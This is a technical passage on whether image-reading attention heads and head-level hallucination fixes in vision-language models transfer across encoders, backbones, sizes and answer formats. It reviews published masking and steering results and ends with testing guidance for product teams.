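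Gandikota and Bau suspect that it matters whether developers train the encoder together with the language model or keep it frozen. Their results with other models fit this idea:

| Model | Encoder during training | Answers that match the chosen panel (%) | Same, other heads redirected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis1.5-8B | trained | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | trained | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | trained | 62.7 | 31.0 |
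| LLaVA-1.5-13B | frozen | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | frozen | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Bunny-3B | frozen | 8.3 | 0.0 |

The most informative comparison is between Ovis1.5 and Bunny, because both use the SigLIP encoder, which Ovis1.5 fine-tunes and Bunny leaves unchanged. But Ovis1.5 has 8 billion parameters and Bunny has 3 billion, so their language backbones differ too. Size alone probably doesn't explain Bunny's low score, since the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B reached 68.6%. Gandikota and Bau present the role of the encoder as a hypothesis and leave a controlled test to future work.

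The low scores may have other explanations. Bunny's 8.3% is below chance, and incoherent answers count as misses, so the edit may have disrupted its replies. If a strip of six panels is shrunk to fit LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input, each panel is only about 56 pixels, or four image tokens, wide, which may be too narrow for the model to tell the panels apart.

A model may also have image-reading heads despite a low steering score. Masking 20 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, from the same family as a model that scored poorly here, destroyed its ability to place boxes. A model may need certain heads to place boxes but still draw much of its scene description from elsewhere.

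*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) swaps only the vision encoder and keeps the rest of the pipeline identical, including the language model, Vicuna-7B. Ranking the heads in each of the resulting models would show how much the ranking depends on the encoder alone. The swap doesn't isolate the encoder perfectly, because the encoder determines the number of image tokens and the length of their vectors, so the projector has to learn a new conversion. A rule that adds up attention over the image could also give different scores just because there are more tokens. Masking the selected heads would be a safer comparison because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Training one model twice with the same encoder and different random seeds would also help, since the overlap between the heads selected in those two runs is the most that could be expected after a change of encoder.

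## Changing the model's size or language backbone

A list of head positions found in one model does not apply to a model with a different language backbone, but the procedure for finding the heads usually still works. The same is true of a larger or smaller model from the same family, because developers normally pretrain each size separately. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B have the same training recipe, but their backbones share no weights.

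### Why head numbers are arbitrary

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes the layer's output for an input $X$, with one row per token, as

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}$$

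$W_{Q,i}$, $W_{K,i}$ and $W_{V,i}$ are the matrices that produce head $i$'s queries, keys and values, and $W_{O,i}$ is its part of the output matrix. Swapping all four matrices between two heads only reorders the terms in the sum over heads. A layer with 32 heads, as in LLaVA-1.5-7B, can therefore be arranged in about $2.6\times10^{35}$ ways without changing its output.

Suppose a layer has two heads. Head 0 reads the image and adds (2, 0) to the running state, while head 1 reads the previous word and adds (0, 1), for a total of (2, 1). A second model is identical except that the two heads are swapped. Its total is also (2, 1), so the two models always give the same reply. But masking head 0 removes the image from the first model and the previous word from the second. If the image-reading head has an image attention of 0.8 and the other has 0.1, the correlation between the two models' image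 attention, matched by head number, is −1.

Because pretraining starts from random weights, two vision-language models agree on positions only if they inherit the order from the same backbone.

According to *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024), an attention layer is in practice determined by two products per head, $W_{Q,i}W_{K,i}^{\top}$ (where the head attends) and $W_{V,i}W_{O,i}$ (what it passes on). *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) adds that, for all but a negligible set of weights, two layers compute the same function only if their heads match after reordering. So it makes sense to look for a head's counterpart by comparing what the heads do.

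Heads in separately trained models may not match one to one, because two heads can divide the work of one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that a head is equal to the sum of two heads with the same attention weights, one producing a fraction $\alpha$ of its output and the other $1-\alpha$. A larger model might therefore use two heads for what a smaller model does with one, and masking either of the two would remove only part of the effect.

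### What a correlation below 0.1 shows

Bi and colleagues compared their nine LLaVA variants by correlating the heads' image attention and concentration between models. The correlation was above 0.8 between base models and their variants and below 0.1 between models from different families. They conclude that models in the same family share visual heads while different families have distinct ones, and attribute this to pretraining.

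The high figure is informative because the variants differ in several ways. LLaVA-1.6 receives up to four times as many image tokens as LLaVA-1.5, and its developers trained the whole model instead of freezing the vision encoder. ViP-LLaVA takes features from several layers of CLIP. Head positions evidently persist despite such changes. Bi and colleagues don't say how they paired the heads of a 32×32 grid with those of a 40×40 grid, so it is unclear whether the high figure also covers comparisons between the 7B and 13B models.

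The low figure is much harder to interpret, since even two models with identical mechanisms could produce it. Take a model and a copy with the heads of each layer in random order. The expected correlation between their head scores is

$$\mathbb E[r]=\frac{\text{variance of the layer averages}}{\text{variance of all head scores}}$$

The reordering destroys all agreement within layers, so only the differences between layers remain. For example, if the 20 heads on Park and colleagues' RefCOCO list for Qwen2.5-VL-7B each score 1 and the other 764 score 0, the expected correlation between this model and its reordered copy is 0.16, although the two would behave identically. If the listed heads were also one layer later in the copy, the expected correlation would be 0.03.

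A figure below 0.1 is therefore good evidence against reusing positions, but it gives almost no evidence about whether two families read images differently. It does suggest that their visual heads are not concentrated in exactly the same layers, unless the layers differ little to begin with.

On RefCOCO, the published lists of the top 20 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B share only one position, layer 18, head 15, which ranks last in the first list and fourth in the second. This is probably a coincidence, because two lists that matched only in how many heads they take from each layer would share at least one position about 44% of the time.

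### The same search on eight backbones

Researchers often call a kind of head "universal", a term that is easy to misunderstand. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses it for heads that show the same attention pattern in different models, such as heads that attend to the previous token. Here it means that every model has such heads, but their layer and number may differ.

Park and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of this kind for image reading. Their procedure broke grounding in eleven models, which have eight different language backbones. The table shows RefCOCO accuracy (%) for the five models whose backbones are not mentioned above.

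| Model | Language backbone | No masking | 20 random heads masked | Top 20 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-10B | Gemma 2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | DeepSeekMoE | 93.0 | 91.6 | 21.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternLM2.5 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 11.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | GLM | 86.4 | 85.8 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | Phi | 74.2 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

Masking the selected heads removed between 76% and 88% of each model's accuracy, while masking random heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points. The models come from different developers, so they probably did not all inherit this dependence on particular heads from one pretrained model. The procedure also worked on DeepSeek-VL2, a mixture-of-experts model that sends tokens through different feed-forward networks.

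The only finding common to all eleven models is that removing about 20 heads ruins the boxes. Each model has its own list of heads, and the experiment does not show that they work the same way in every model. Park and colleagues publish the lists for only four models, so readers cannot check from the paper whether, for example, the GLM heads lie at a similar depth to the Gemma heads.

Models on different backbones also depend on their top heads to different degrees. On the Toloka benchmark, masking the top five heads left the two models built on Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, with 7.0% and 29.9% accuracy. The two built on Qwen3, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, kept 48.0% and 59.9%. Part of the reason may be that the Qwen3 backbone has 1,152 heads and the Qwen2.5 backbone has 784, so five heads are a smaller share of the Qwen3 heads. The number of heads to edit has to be retuned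 for each backbone.

The scoring rule may need changing as well. Qian and colleagues developed their image-to-text score on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it subtracts a head's attention to the whole image when an object is absent. In Qwen-VL-Chat, heads give noticeable attention to most of the image whatever the question, so the subtraction would have favoured heads that ignore the image. They therefore dropped that term and kept only attention to the correct region. The original score would still have produced a ranking of the heads in Qwen-VL-Chat, but probably a poor one.

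With newly selected heads, their fix raised accuracy on POPE's random split by 2.1 points in both models. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.2% to 26.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 43.4% to 34.2% in Qwen-VL-Chat.

### Comparing 7B with 13B

The best evidence on size comes from Kang and colleagues, who found localization heads in ten models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, including three model families at two sizes each. The table shows the percentage of objects in the RefCOCO validation set located using the attention maps of three heads.

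| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 73.2 (1.3B) | 85.3 (7B) |
| LLaVA | 80.3 (7B) | 82.8 (13B) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.5 (7B) | 87.2 (13B) |

Kang and colleagues used three heads at every model size, and three seems about right for all of them. When they outlined objects instead of drawing boxes, the average score over the ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five. Five heads did worse than one in every model. The number of useful heads apparently does not grow with model size, although the total number of heads does.

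The best heads are in different positions in the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. In the 7B model, the two best are layer 14, heads 24 and 13. In the 13B model, the three best are layer 15, head 39; layer 16, head 30; and layer 7, head 2. The 7B model has no head 39. Code that tries to mask it there by zeroing its slice of the layer's joined output might mask nothing and report no error, because PyTorch treats a slice past the end as empty.

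Converting to relative depth doesn't solve the problem. Layer 14 of 32 corresponds to layer 17 or 18 of 40, which is close to two of the 13B heads but ten layers away from the third.

These results come from attention maps alone. On RefCOCOg, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a correct box for 2.9% of the phrases and the 13B version for 5.3%, while the attention maps of their localization heads gave 82.3% and 84.3%. Masking heads can't reveal much here because both models already fail to write a correct box for most phrases. Park and colleagues did run masking tests, but none of their model families appears at two sizes, so the tests don't show whether the effects of masking hold across sizes. The steering experiments of Gandikota and Bau partly fill this gap, because redirecting selected heads changed the answers in both Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

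Results on hallucination detection are similar. Wang and colleagues trained their detector separately on the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and the 13B version did better on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.0 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). They take this as a sign that attention patterns become clearer in larger models. But the detector uses three numbers per head, so it has 4,800 inputs in the 13B model and 3,072 in the 7B model, and the extra inputs might explain such a small gain. Because the input lengths differ, a detector trained on one size can't run on the other.

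There is little evidence on much larger models. Qian and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but their method computes its head scores on the model it repairs, so the test can reveal little about transfer. Even a clear gain would show only that the selection procedure works at that size, not that the heads resemble those of the 7B model or that 20 heads are enough for tasks such as placing boxes.

### Architectures with fewer heads to select

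Only 8 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers use full attention, whereas every method so far assumes that each layer has ordinary attention heads with readable weights. Those 8 layers have 16 heads each, so Wang and colleagues had just 128 heads to work with.

Their detector still reached an AUROC of 0.977 on POPE, nearly the same as on Qwen3-VL-8B (0.979). On captions, however, Qwen3.5 was the only one of their six models on which another detector did better. That detector, which uses the heads' output vectors instead of their attention shares, led by 0.5 points on M-HalDetect and 1.3 on COCO captions. Perhaps the attention shares from eight layers miss something that matters more for captions, but one model isn't enough to tell.

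With so few head positions, masking 20 heads would remove 16% of them, compared with 1.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B, so masking random heads would probably do far more damage. Two unrelated top-20 lists would share about three heads by chance, compared with 0.35 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The other 24 layers may also carry image information to the answer, and masking heads in the full-attention layers would not stop them. A small drop in accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model has no specialised image-reading components.

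Kang and colleagues' method also depends on how a model handles image tokens. It turns attention into a map, so each token must correspond to a known square of the picture. The researchers consider it less suitable for models that pool image tokens or otherwise lose this spatial order. For such models, one must first work out which part of the picture each token covers.

### Matching heads by function

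An engineer who only wants to edit a new model can rerun the head selection on it. Testing whether two models use the same mechanism requires matching heads between them, which is more work.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, developed a matching method for text models. They trained models with the same architecture and data from different random starting weights, then gave them the same 100 prompts. For each head $h$ in one model, they looked for the most similar head $g$ in the same layer of another:

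$$m_h=\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\bigl(A^h(p),\,B^g(p)\bigr)$$

Here $A^h(p)$ and $B^g(p)$ are the two heads' full attention matrices on prompt $p$, flattened into vectors, and $\mathcal P$ is the set of prompts. The order of the heads no longer matters because each head may match any other in its layer.

In a model with eight layers, the average similarity between a head and its best match was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly. Most heads' best matches were still at the same depth, though those of middle-layer heads were often in a neighbouring layer. Image-reading heads may therefore be hard to match, since most studies find them in the middle layers. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and one image adds 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5.

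Models with dissimilar heads can apparently still compute much the same result. Bali and colleagues found that the running state was consistently more similar between training runs than the heads that feed into it. Training with the AdamW optimiser, which keeps weights small, made heads in the deeper models more alike with almost no change in the quality of their predictions. These models handled only text, and the largest had 124 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for models about 60 times that size.

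The method needs some changes for vision-language models with different backbones. Their tokenizers and encoders split the same input into different numbers of tokens, so the attention matrices have different shapes and a direct comparison is impossible. One could instead compare attention to labelled objects:

1. Give both models the same images, each with several labelled objects, and the same question about one of the objects.
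2. For each head, record the share of attention that falls on each object when the model begins its reply. Each entry now refers to the same object in both models.
3. Subtract the average over all heads in that model, because large objects probably attract more attention from nearly every head.
4. On half of the images, correlate each selected head with every head in the other model and keep the best match.
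5. Recompute the correlation for these pairs on the other half.
6. Mask the matched heads in both models and compare the damage with that from masking unmatched heads in the same layers.

The fifth step guards against chance matches. With 500 objects, the best of 1,600 unrelated heads would reach a correlation of about 0.15. The sixth is needed because two heads can attend to the same object and pass on different information. Masking matched groups is also better than masking single pairs, because one model may split among several heads the work that the other does with one.

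## Deciding whether a head-level fix will carry over

A fix that works in one setting may do nothing in another or make the replies worse, and published comparisons contain examples of both. They also show that the list of heads, the number of heads, the strength of the edit and the rule that triggers it can each fail to transfer.

### What a fix changes

The fix by Qian and colleagues is typical. Before a layer adds its heads' outputs to the running state, the fix multiplies each output by a factor:

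$$\text{update}=\sum_h \lambda_h\,o^h$$

The factor $\lambda_h$ is 0 for heads that drive hallucination, 2 for heads that support correct words or attend to the right region, and 1 for all others. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this switches off 20 heads and doubles at most 30, together about 5% of the model's heads.

Other fixes change what a head attends to. AD-HH, a decoding-time fix by Yang and colleagues, weakens the attention that hallucination-driving heads give to text. PAI (2024) strengthens attention to the image. VCD (2024) runs the model a second time on a noisy copy of the image and subtracts part of the resulting word scores from the normal ones, without editing any heads.

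### One fix, three answer formats

Qian and colleagues tested all of these on the same three formats. The table gives, in percent, accuracy on POPE's random split, accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, and the share of captions that mention an object not in the image (CHAIR's sentence score).

| Fix | LLaVA-1.5-7B: yes/no | Multiple choice | Captions (lower is better) | Qwen-VL-Chat: yes/no | Multiple choice | Captions (lower is better) |
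|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 72.8 | 52.2 | 84.5 | 61.8 | 43.4 |
| AD-HH | 85.0 | 78.5 | 33.2 | – | – | – |
| PAI | 86.4 | 78.0 | 28.8 | 85.8 | 57.9 | 17.2 |
| VCD | 86.3 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 85.5 | 66.6 | 46.0 |
| Qian and colleagues' fix | 87.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 | 86.6 | 75.4 | 34.2 |

AD-HH reduced invented objects in captions by more than a third and raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5.7 points. But when Qian and colleagues ran it on nine yes/no test sets (three image collections with three splits each), accuracy never changed by more than 0.1 points. Gains and losses are unlikely to cancel out on all nine sets, so the edit probably changed very few answers.

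Yang and colleagues identified the AD-HH heads using captions of COCO photos. Qian and colleagues don't say whether they kept those heads for all three formats or selected new ones for each. If they kept them, the heads failed to transfer from captions to yes/no questions. If they selected new ones, the method itself doesn't suit yes/no questions. In either case, an engineer with a yes/no product should avoid AD-HH.

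The multiple-choice gain is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. AD-HH, PAI and VCD work in quite different ways, yet all three reached 78.0% to 78.5% accuracy. Qian and colleagues sampled answers from the model's probabilities, so any change that raises the probability of the model's top choice would raise accuracy, whichever heads it modifies. Applying AD-HH to random heads would test this explanation.

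PAI fails more harmfully when the model changes. It raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5.2 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B but lowered it by 3.9 points on Qwen-VL-Chat. Its largest apparent gain was on Qwen-VL-Chat's captions, where the share with an invented object fell from 43.4% to 17.2%, but the average caption also shrank from 98.1 to 36.8 words, and the F1 score for the objects mentioned fell from 76.4 to 70.1.

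Transfer worked better between two tests with the same answer format. When Qian and colleagues reused their POPE heads on four parts of the yes/no benchmark MME, the total score (out of 800) rose from 540 to 600, and all four parts improved. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than the averages suggest, because they ran each version three times and the unedited model's total had a standard deviation of 39.7 between runs. A Welch test on the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.1. AD-HH gained 26 points on the same benchmark, well below that standard deviation.

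### Settings that need retuning

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qian and colleagues had to edit more than twice as many heads for captions as for short answers. For captions, they switched off 40 heads and doubled the output of up to 90. On Qwen-VL-Chat, they used the smaller numbers for both formats. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has five times as many heads as LLaVA-1.5-7B, they multiplied the numbers by five. The edit raised that model's accuracy on POPE's random split from 87.7% to 90.7%, but on the adversarial split only from 85.6% to 85.7%.

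Within one format, the exact number of heads and the strength of the edit matter less. When Qian and colleagues varied these settings on POPE's random split, accuracy stayed between 85.6% and 88.3%, compared with 85.1% for the unedited model.

HAVAE, the fix by Chen and colleagues, needs similar adjustments. It adds attention to the image in the selected heads, in proportion to a strength $\alpha$. They selected 300 heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and 450 in their other models, which is 44% of all heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using so many heads may be why the sample used to select them matters little. Selecting heads with 10 images instead of 1,000 raised the share of captions with an invented object only from 18.2% to 18.8%.

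The strength mattered much more. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for ordinary POPE questions and 0.6 or 0.7 for captions. They also needed the higher value for yes/no questions asked during a conversation, so how much text the model has already processed seems to matter as well as the answer format. An engineer who turns a one-question tool into a chat assistant should retune the strength even if every answer is still "yes" or "no".

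Chen and colleagues also report the clearest case of a fix failing when only the model's size changes. They tested the fix from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, which increases attention to the image in a block of layers. It raised POPE accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B but lowered it from 82.6% to 71.4% on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Because half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, accuracy and F1 determine the error rates. By that calculation, the unedited 13B model wrongly answered yes for roughly 30% of absent objects, and the edited model did so for more than half.

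A team that tested only captions would have missed this. On the same 13B model, the fix cut the share of captions with an invented object from 41.6% to 29.0%, and F1 rose slightly. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival method, so its developers might have found better settings for the larger model. But a team that copies settings from a paper could also end up with settings that don't suit its model.

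### Selecting heads again, or at every token

The simplest response is to select heads again for each model and format. Qian and colleagues did this, and theirs is the only fix in the table that improved every format on both models. The selection takes little compute and adds none to generating a reply. But it needs labelled examples in each format, and the resulting list of heads is the same for every image.

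A fixed list of heads can be wrong for a particular image, as He and colleagues found when they compared one with a fresh selection for each image. SPIN (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suppresses the heads with low image attention at each step of the reply. An outside test gives little support for it. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ran SPIN on 400 COCO photos with LLaVA-1.5-7B, limiting captions to 64, 80 or 128 tokens. With SPIN, the share of captions with an invented object went from 28.0% to 30.3%, from 36.5% to 36.8% and from 51.3% to 47.5% at those three limits, with overlapping confidence intervals each time. Sandhu and colleagues have a competing method, and they present the result as specific to their protocol.

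Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, report better results from choosing heads at every token. They split each head's output into the part that comes from image tokens and the part that comes from text tokens, $o^h=o^h_{\text{img}}+o^h_{\text{txt}}$. Then they estimate how much each part pushes the model toward the word it is about to write:

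$$\Delta^h_{\text{img}}=G^h\cdot o^h_{\text{img}},\qquad \Delta^h_{\text{txt}}=G^h\cdot o^h_{\text{txt}}$$

$G^h$ is the gradient of the word's log-probability with respect to the head's output. If the image part of a head scores −0.2 and the text part scores +0.6, the image part counts against the word, but the text part outweighs it. Cheng and colleagues look for heads whose two parts disagree, pick those where the text part dominates most (about 11 heads worked best), and weaken only the text part.

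With this method, POPE accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 83.3% to 90.3% on the random split, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%. The captions did not get shorter (98.1 words against 93.4), and they mentioned about as many of the real objects. The results on Qwen-VL-Chat were similar.

This seems to avoid the problem of unstable head lists, but some choices still depend on the model and the answer format. The best layers to edit were 8 to 19 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 10 to 24 in Qwen-VL-Chat. For yes/no questions, Cheng and colleagues replace the word's log-probability with the difference between "Yes" and "No", so using the method requires knowing the answer format. The method also takes 2.27 times as long per token (139 milliseconds instead of 61).

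It is also unclear how much the choice of heads matters here. The method treats a head differently depending on which of its parts supports the word. When Cheng and colleagues left out one type of head or the other, the sentence score for captions was 34.7% or 35.2%, only slightly worse than the 34.2% with both (lower is better). Weakening the text part of randomly chosen heads in the same layers would show whether disagreement between a head's parts identifies the right heads.

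### Editing only when a detector fires

Another response is to keep a fixed list of heads but intervene only on some questions. MACI, by Jiang and colleagues, zeroes the hallucination-driving heads only for questions that seem to contain a false claim. Its classifier uses the outputs of the hallucination-resisting heads at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the models followed a false claim about an object, and their accuracy on ordinary questions.

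| Model | Follows the false claim (%) | Accuracy on ordinary questions (%) | Break-even share of false-claim questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 24.1 | 78.2 → 77.7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 26.4 | 74.7 → 74.6 | 2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 26.2 | 71.9 → 70.0 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 46.8 | 73.5 → 68.8 | 17 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 67.6 | 63.4 → 56.9 | 26 |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. If the fix lowers the hallucination rate by $r$ points on questions with a false claim and accuracy by $c$ points on ordinary ones, it prevents more errors than it causes only when the share of false-claim questions exceeds

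$$p^*=\frac{c}{r+c}$$

This assumes both kinds of error are equally bad, which may not be true for a medical product, for example. On InternVL3-8B, $r$ is 22.2 and $c$ is 4.7, so at least one question in six would have to contain a false claim for the fix to help overall. Few products are likely to get that many such questions. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the fix helps much less but does almost no harm.

MACI keeps 75% to 93% of the reduction in hallucination rate that Jiang and colleagues got by zeroing the same heads on every question. They don't compare the accuracy lost by always zeroing the heads with the accuracy lost under MACI, so their table doesn't show how much accuracy the detector preserves. They also tested ASCD, which selects heads by attention statistics. ASCD lowered ordinary accuracy in all five models, by up to 14.7 points, and reduced the hallucination rate only in InternVL3-8B.

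HALMES uses attention heads only for detection. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, apply methods like VCD when a small neural network judges that the caption is drifting toward an invented object. The general name for these methods is contrastive decoding, and they change the score $s(w)$ of each word $w$ as follows:

$$s'(w)=(1+\alpha)\,s(w)-\alpha\,s_{\text{distorted}}(w)$$

With $\alpha=1$, a word that scores 3.0 with the real image and 2.8 with the distorted one ends at 3.2. A second word that scores 2.9 and 1.5 ends at 4.3 and overtakes the first, because its score depended more on the image.

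The network takes as input each head's attention to the image over the preceding words, plus four averages. Hu and colleagues trained it on captions of 5,000 COCO photos. Its AUROC was 0.91 on both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, but it turned contrastive decoding on at about 70% of the steps, so it is not very selective.

Hu and colleagues included a control that most studies of this kind lack. They turned contrastive decoding on at 70% of the steps, chosen at random or in a regular cycle instead of by the detector. The share of captions with an invented object was 36.9% with random steps and 36.5% with the regular cycle, about the same as with no fix (37.0%) or with contrastive decoding at every step (36.4%). With the detector it was 32.4%. This suggests that the detector helps, but the test used only 100 photos, so a share of 35% has a standard error of almost five points.

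On Qwen3-VL-8B, the detector transferred poorly from COCO to another caption benchmark, AMBER. Hu and colleagues combined it with five contrastive methods. On COCO photos, 29.0% to 31.8% of the captions from these combinations contained an invented object, compared with 33.6% when the unedited model sampled its words. On AMBER, all five combinations did worse than the unedited model, at 37.3% to 40.0% compared with 35.6%. This is easy to miss because the paper mostly compares each combination with the contrastive method running at every step. On InternVL3.5-8B, four of the five combinations beat the unedited model on AMBER.

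Sandhu and colleagues tried a simpler trigger in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They lowered the scores of object words whenever 32 selected heads put less than 8% of their attention on the image. Used alone, this reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 37.0% to 31.0%, but did not significantly change the share of invented objects among all mentions. The object words come from COCO, as do the ones CHAIR checks, so the trigger can't act on invented objects outside that vocabulary and CHAIR can't detect them. The 8% threshold for captions is also unlikely to suit yes/no questions, where errors can come with more attention to the image.

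Choosing new heads for each format is best when the format is known in advance, as it is for most products. Choosing heads at every token makes sense if the inputs vary widely and the extra time is acceptable. A detector reduces the damage to ordinary replies, but it also has to transfer.

### What to re-check after each kind of change

The table gives the minimum testing that the evidence supports for each kind of change. "Candidates" means that the old list is worth testing but can't be relied on until it has been tested.

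| What changes | What to reuse | What to run again | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question, same answer format | The list, number of heads and strength | The fixed and unfixed model on the new wording | The gain disappears |
| Kind of image | The list, as candidates | Head selection on the new images; any detector | The old list does clearly worse than a new one |
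| Answer format, or much longer context | The selection code | Selection, number of heads, strength | The gain comes with shorter replies or more unreadable ones |
| Task, same format | The list, as candidates; no thresholds or directions | Masking on the new task; any detector | Masking the list does no more damage than masking random heads |
| Vision encoder or instruction tuning, same backbone | The list, as candidates | Cross-masking with 5, 10 and 20 heads; number of heads, strength | The borrowed list does clearly less damage than the model's own |
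| Size or language backbone | The selection code | Everything, including a check that the scoring rule suits the model | No small set of heads does more than random heads |

The evidence supports reusing a fix unaltered only across changes in wording, and it comes from short prompts. A new system prompt or chat template belongs in the answer-format row until someone tests it.

Every row needs the same controls: the unedited model, run with the same decoding settings and answer-parsing code, and at least 19 layer-matched random lists of heads. The test should use the same edit as the product, because masking a list of heads can affect the results even when amplifying those heads doesn't help.

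It also helps to count the answers that the fix repairs and those that it breaks. If it repairs $b$ answers out of $n$ and breaks $c$, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose a fix repairs 100 of 3,000 answers and breaks 70. The gain is 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 0.43, so it is probably real, though the true error would be somewhat larger if several questions were about the same photo. The counts of repaired and broken answers also distinguish fixes with the same average gain. A fix that repairs 15 answers and breaks 15 has no net effect, and neither does one that repairs 300 and breaks 300, but the first changes 1% of the answers and the second changes 20%.

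Some results should stop a release, whatever has changed. One is a gain that also appears when the same fix is applied to random heads, since the gain then doesn't depend on which heads were chosen. Another is a loss on ordinary inputs beyond what the product can tolerate, and the team should set that limit before the test. The release should also stop if the product's parser fails on more replies than before, or if performance clearly drops on a task the fix was never meant to affect, such as finding a passage in a long text document.

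### From yes/no answers to captions

Suppose a team runs LLaVA-1.5-7B in a product that answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". It applies Qian and colleagues' fix, with 20 heads switched off and up to 30 doubled, which raises accuracy by about two points. The team now wants the same model to write captions.

The old list of heads is a poor starting point because both the ranking of heads and the route image information takes through the model change with the answer format. The team should still test it, since doing so takes little effort and shows whether a second list is necessary. No published study reports this exact transfer.

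The team needs photos with a complete list of the objects in them, because a correct word looks like a hallucination if its object isn't on the list. Qian and colleagues selected their caption heads on 500 COCO photos. The team could use 500 photos to select heads, 500 for tuning and 500 for the final test, preferably from its own product. COCO photos would do for a first attempt, although COCO labels only a short list of object types.

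**Prompt and length.** Heads should be selected, and the fix tested, with the product's own caption prompt and length limit, because results at one limit are a poor guide to results at another. In Sandhu and colleagues' test, the unedited LLaVA-1.5-7B included invented objects in 28.0% of its captions with a 64-token limit and 51.3% with a 128-token limit.

**Selection and tuning.** The team scores each head at the object words in the model's own captions and switches off the heads that favour invented objects over real ones. Qian and colleagues' setting for captions (40 heads switched off and up to 90 doubled) is a sensible first try. Testing half and twice those numbers would show whether the result is sensitive to them.

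The team tests the unedited model, the new list, the old yes/no list and at least 19 random lists on the last 500 photos. For each, it records the share of captions with an invented object, the share of real objects mentioned and the average caption length.

Shorter captions alone can produce a large gain. If 5% of object mentions are invented, independently of one another, a caption with ten mentions contains at least one invented object 40% of the time, and a caption with five mentions 23% of the time. The score nearly halves, although each mention is as likely to be invented as before.

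Sandhu and colleagues' full method combines the 8% trigger with a small adapter trained on the 32 heads. It cut the share of captions with an invented object from 37.0% to 23.0%, but the captions also shrank from 61 to 30 words, and they mentioned 70% of the real objects, down from 78%. An adapter trained on random heads from the same layers had no effect, so the choice of heads mattered. Still, it may have mattered mainly by making the captions shorter, because the training examples were short COCO captions. Limiting both models to the same number of tokens did not settle the question, since the edited model still wrote far fewer words.

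The team can run a stricter check by cutting each of the unedited model's captions to the length of the edited model's caption for the same photo, then scoring both again. If the difference in scores disappears, the fix has only shortened the captions, and a lower length limit would have the same effect without editing any heads.

A result like Qian and colleagues', where the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.2% to 26.6%, would justify a release if caption length and mentions of real objects held steady. With 500 captions, each share has a standard error of about two points, so a 25-point drop is far larger than sampling error would explain. A drop from 52% to 48% would not be convincing without a paired comparison. Even after the larger drop, about a quarter of the captions still contain an invented object. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, the unedited model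 invented two bowls beside a blender, and the edited model replaced them with an invented cup.

If the new list passes, the team should keep both lists and choose between them by the type of request. It should test the caption fix on yes/no questions before using it there, because in LLaVA-1.5-13B a fix that improved captions made the model confirm absent objects. If users can ask yes/no questions after receiving a caption, the model answers with a long text already in its context, so the team has to test the yes/no list again in that setting and probably retune its strength.
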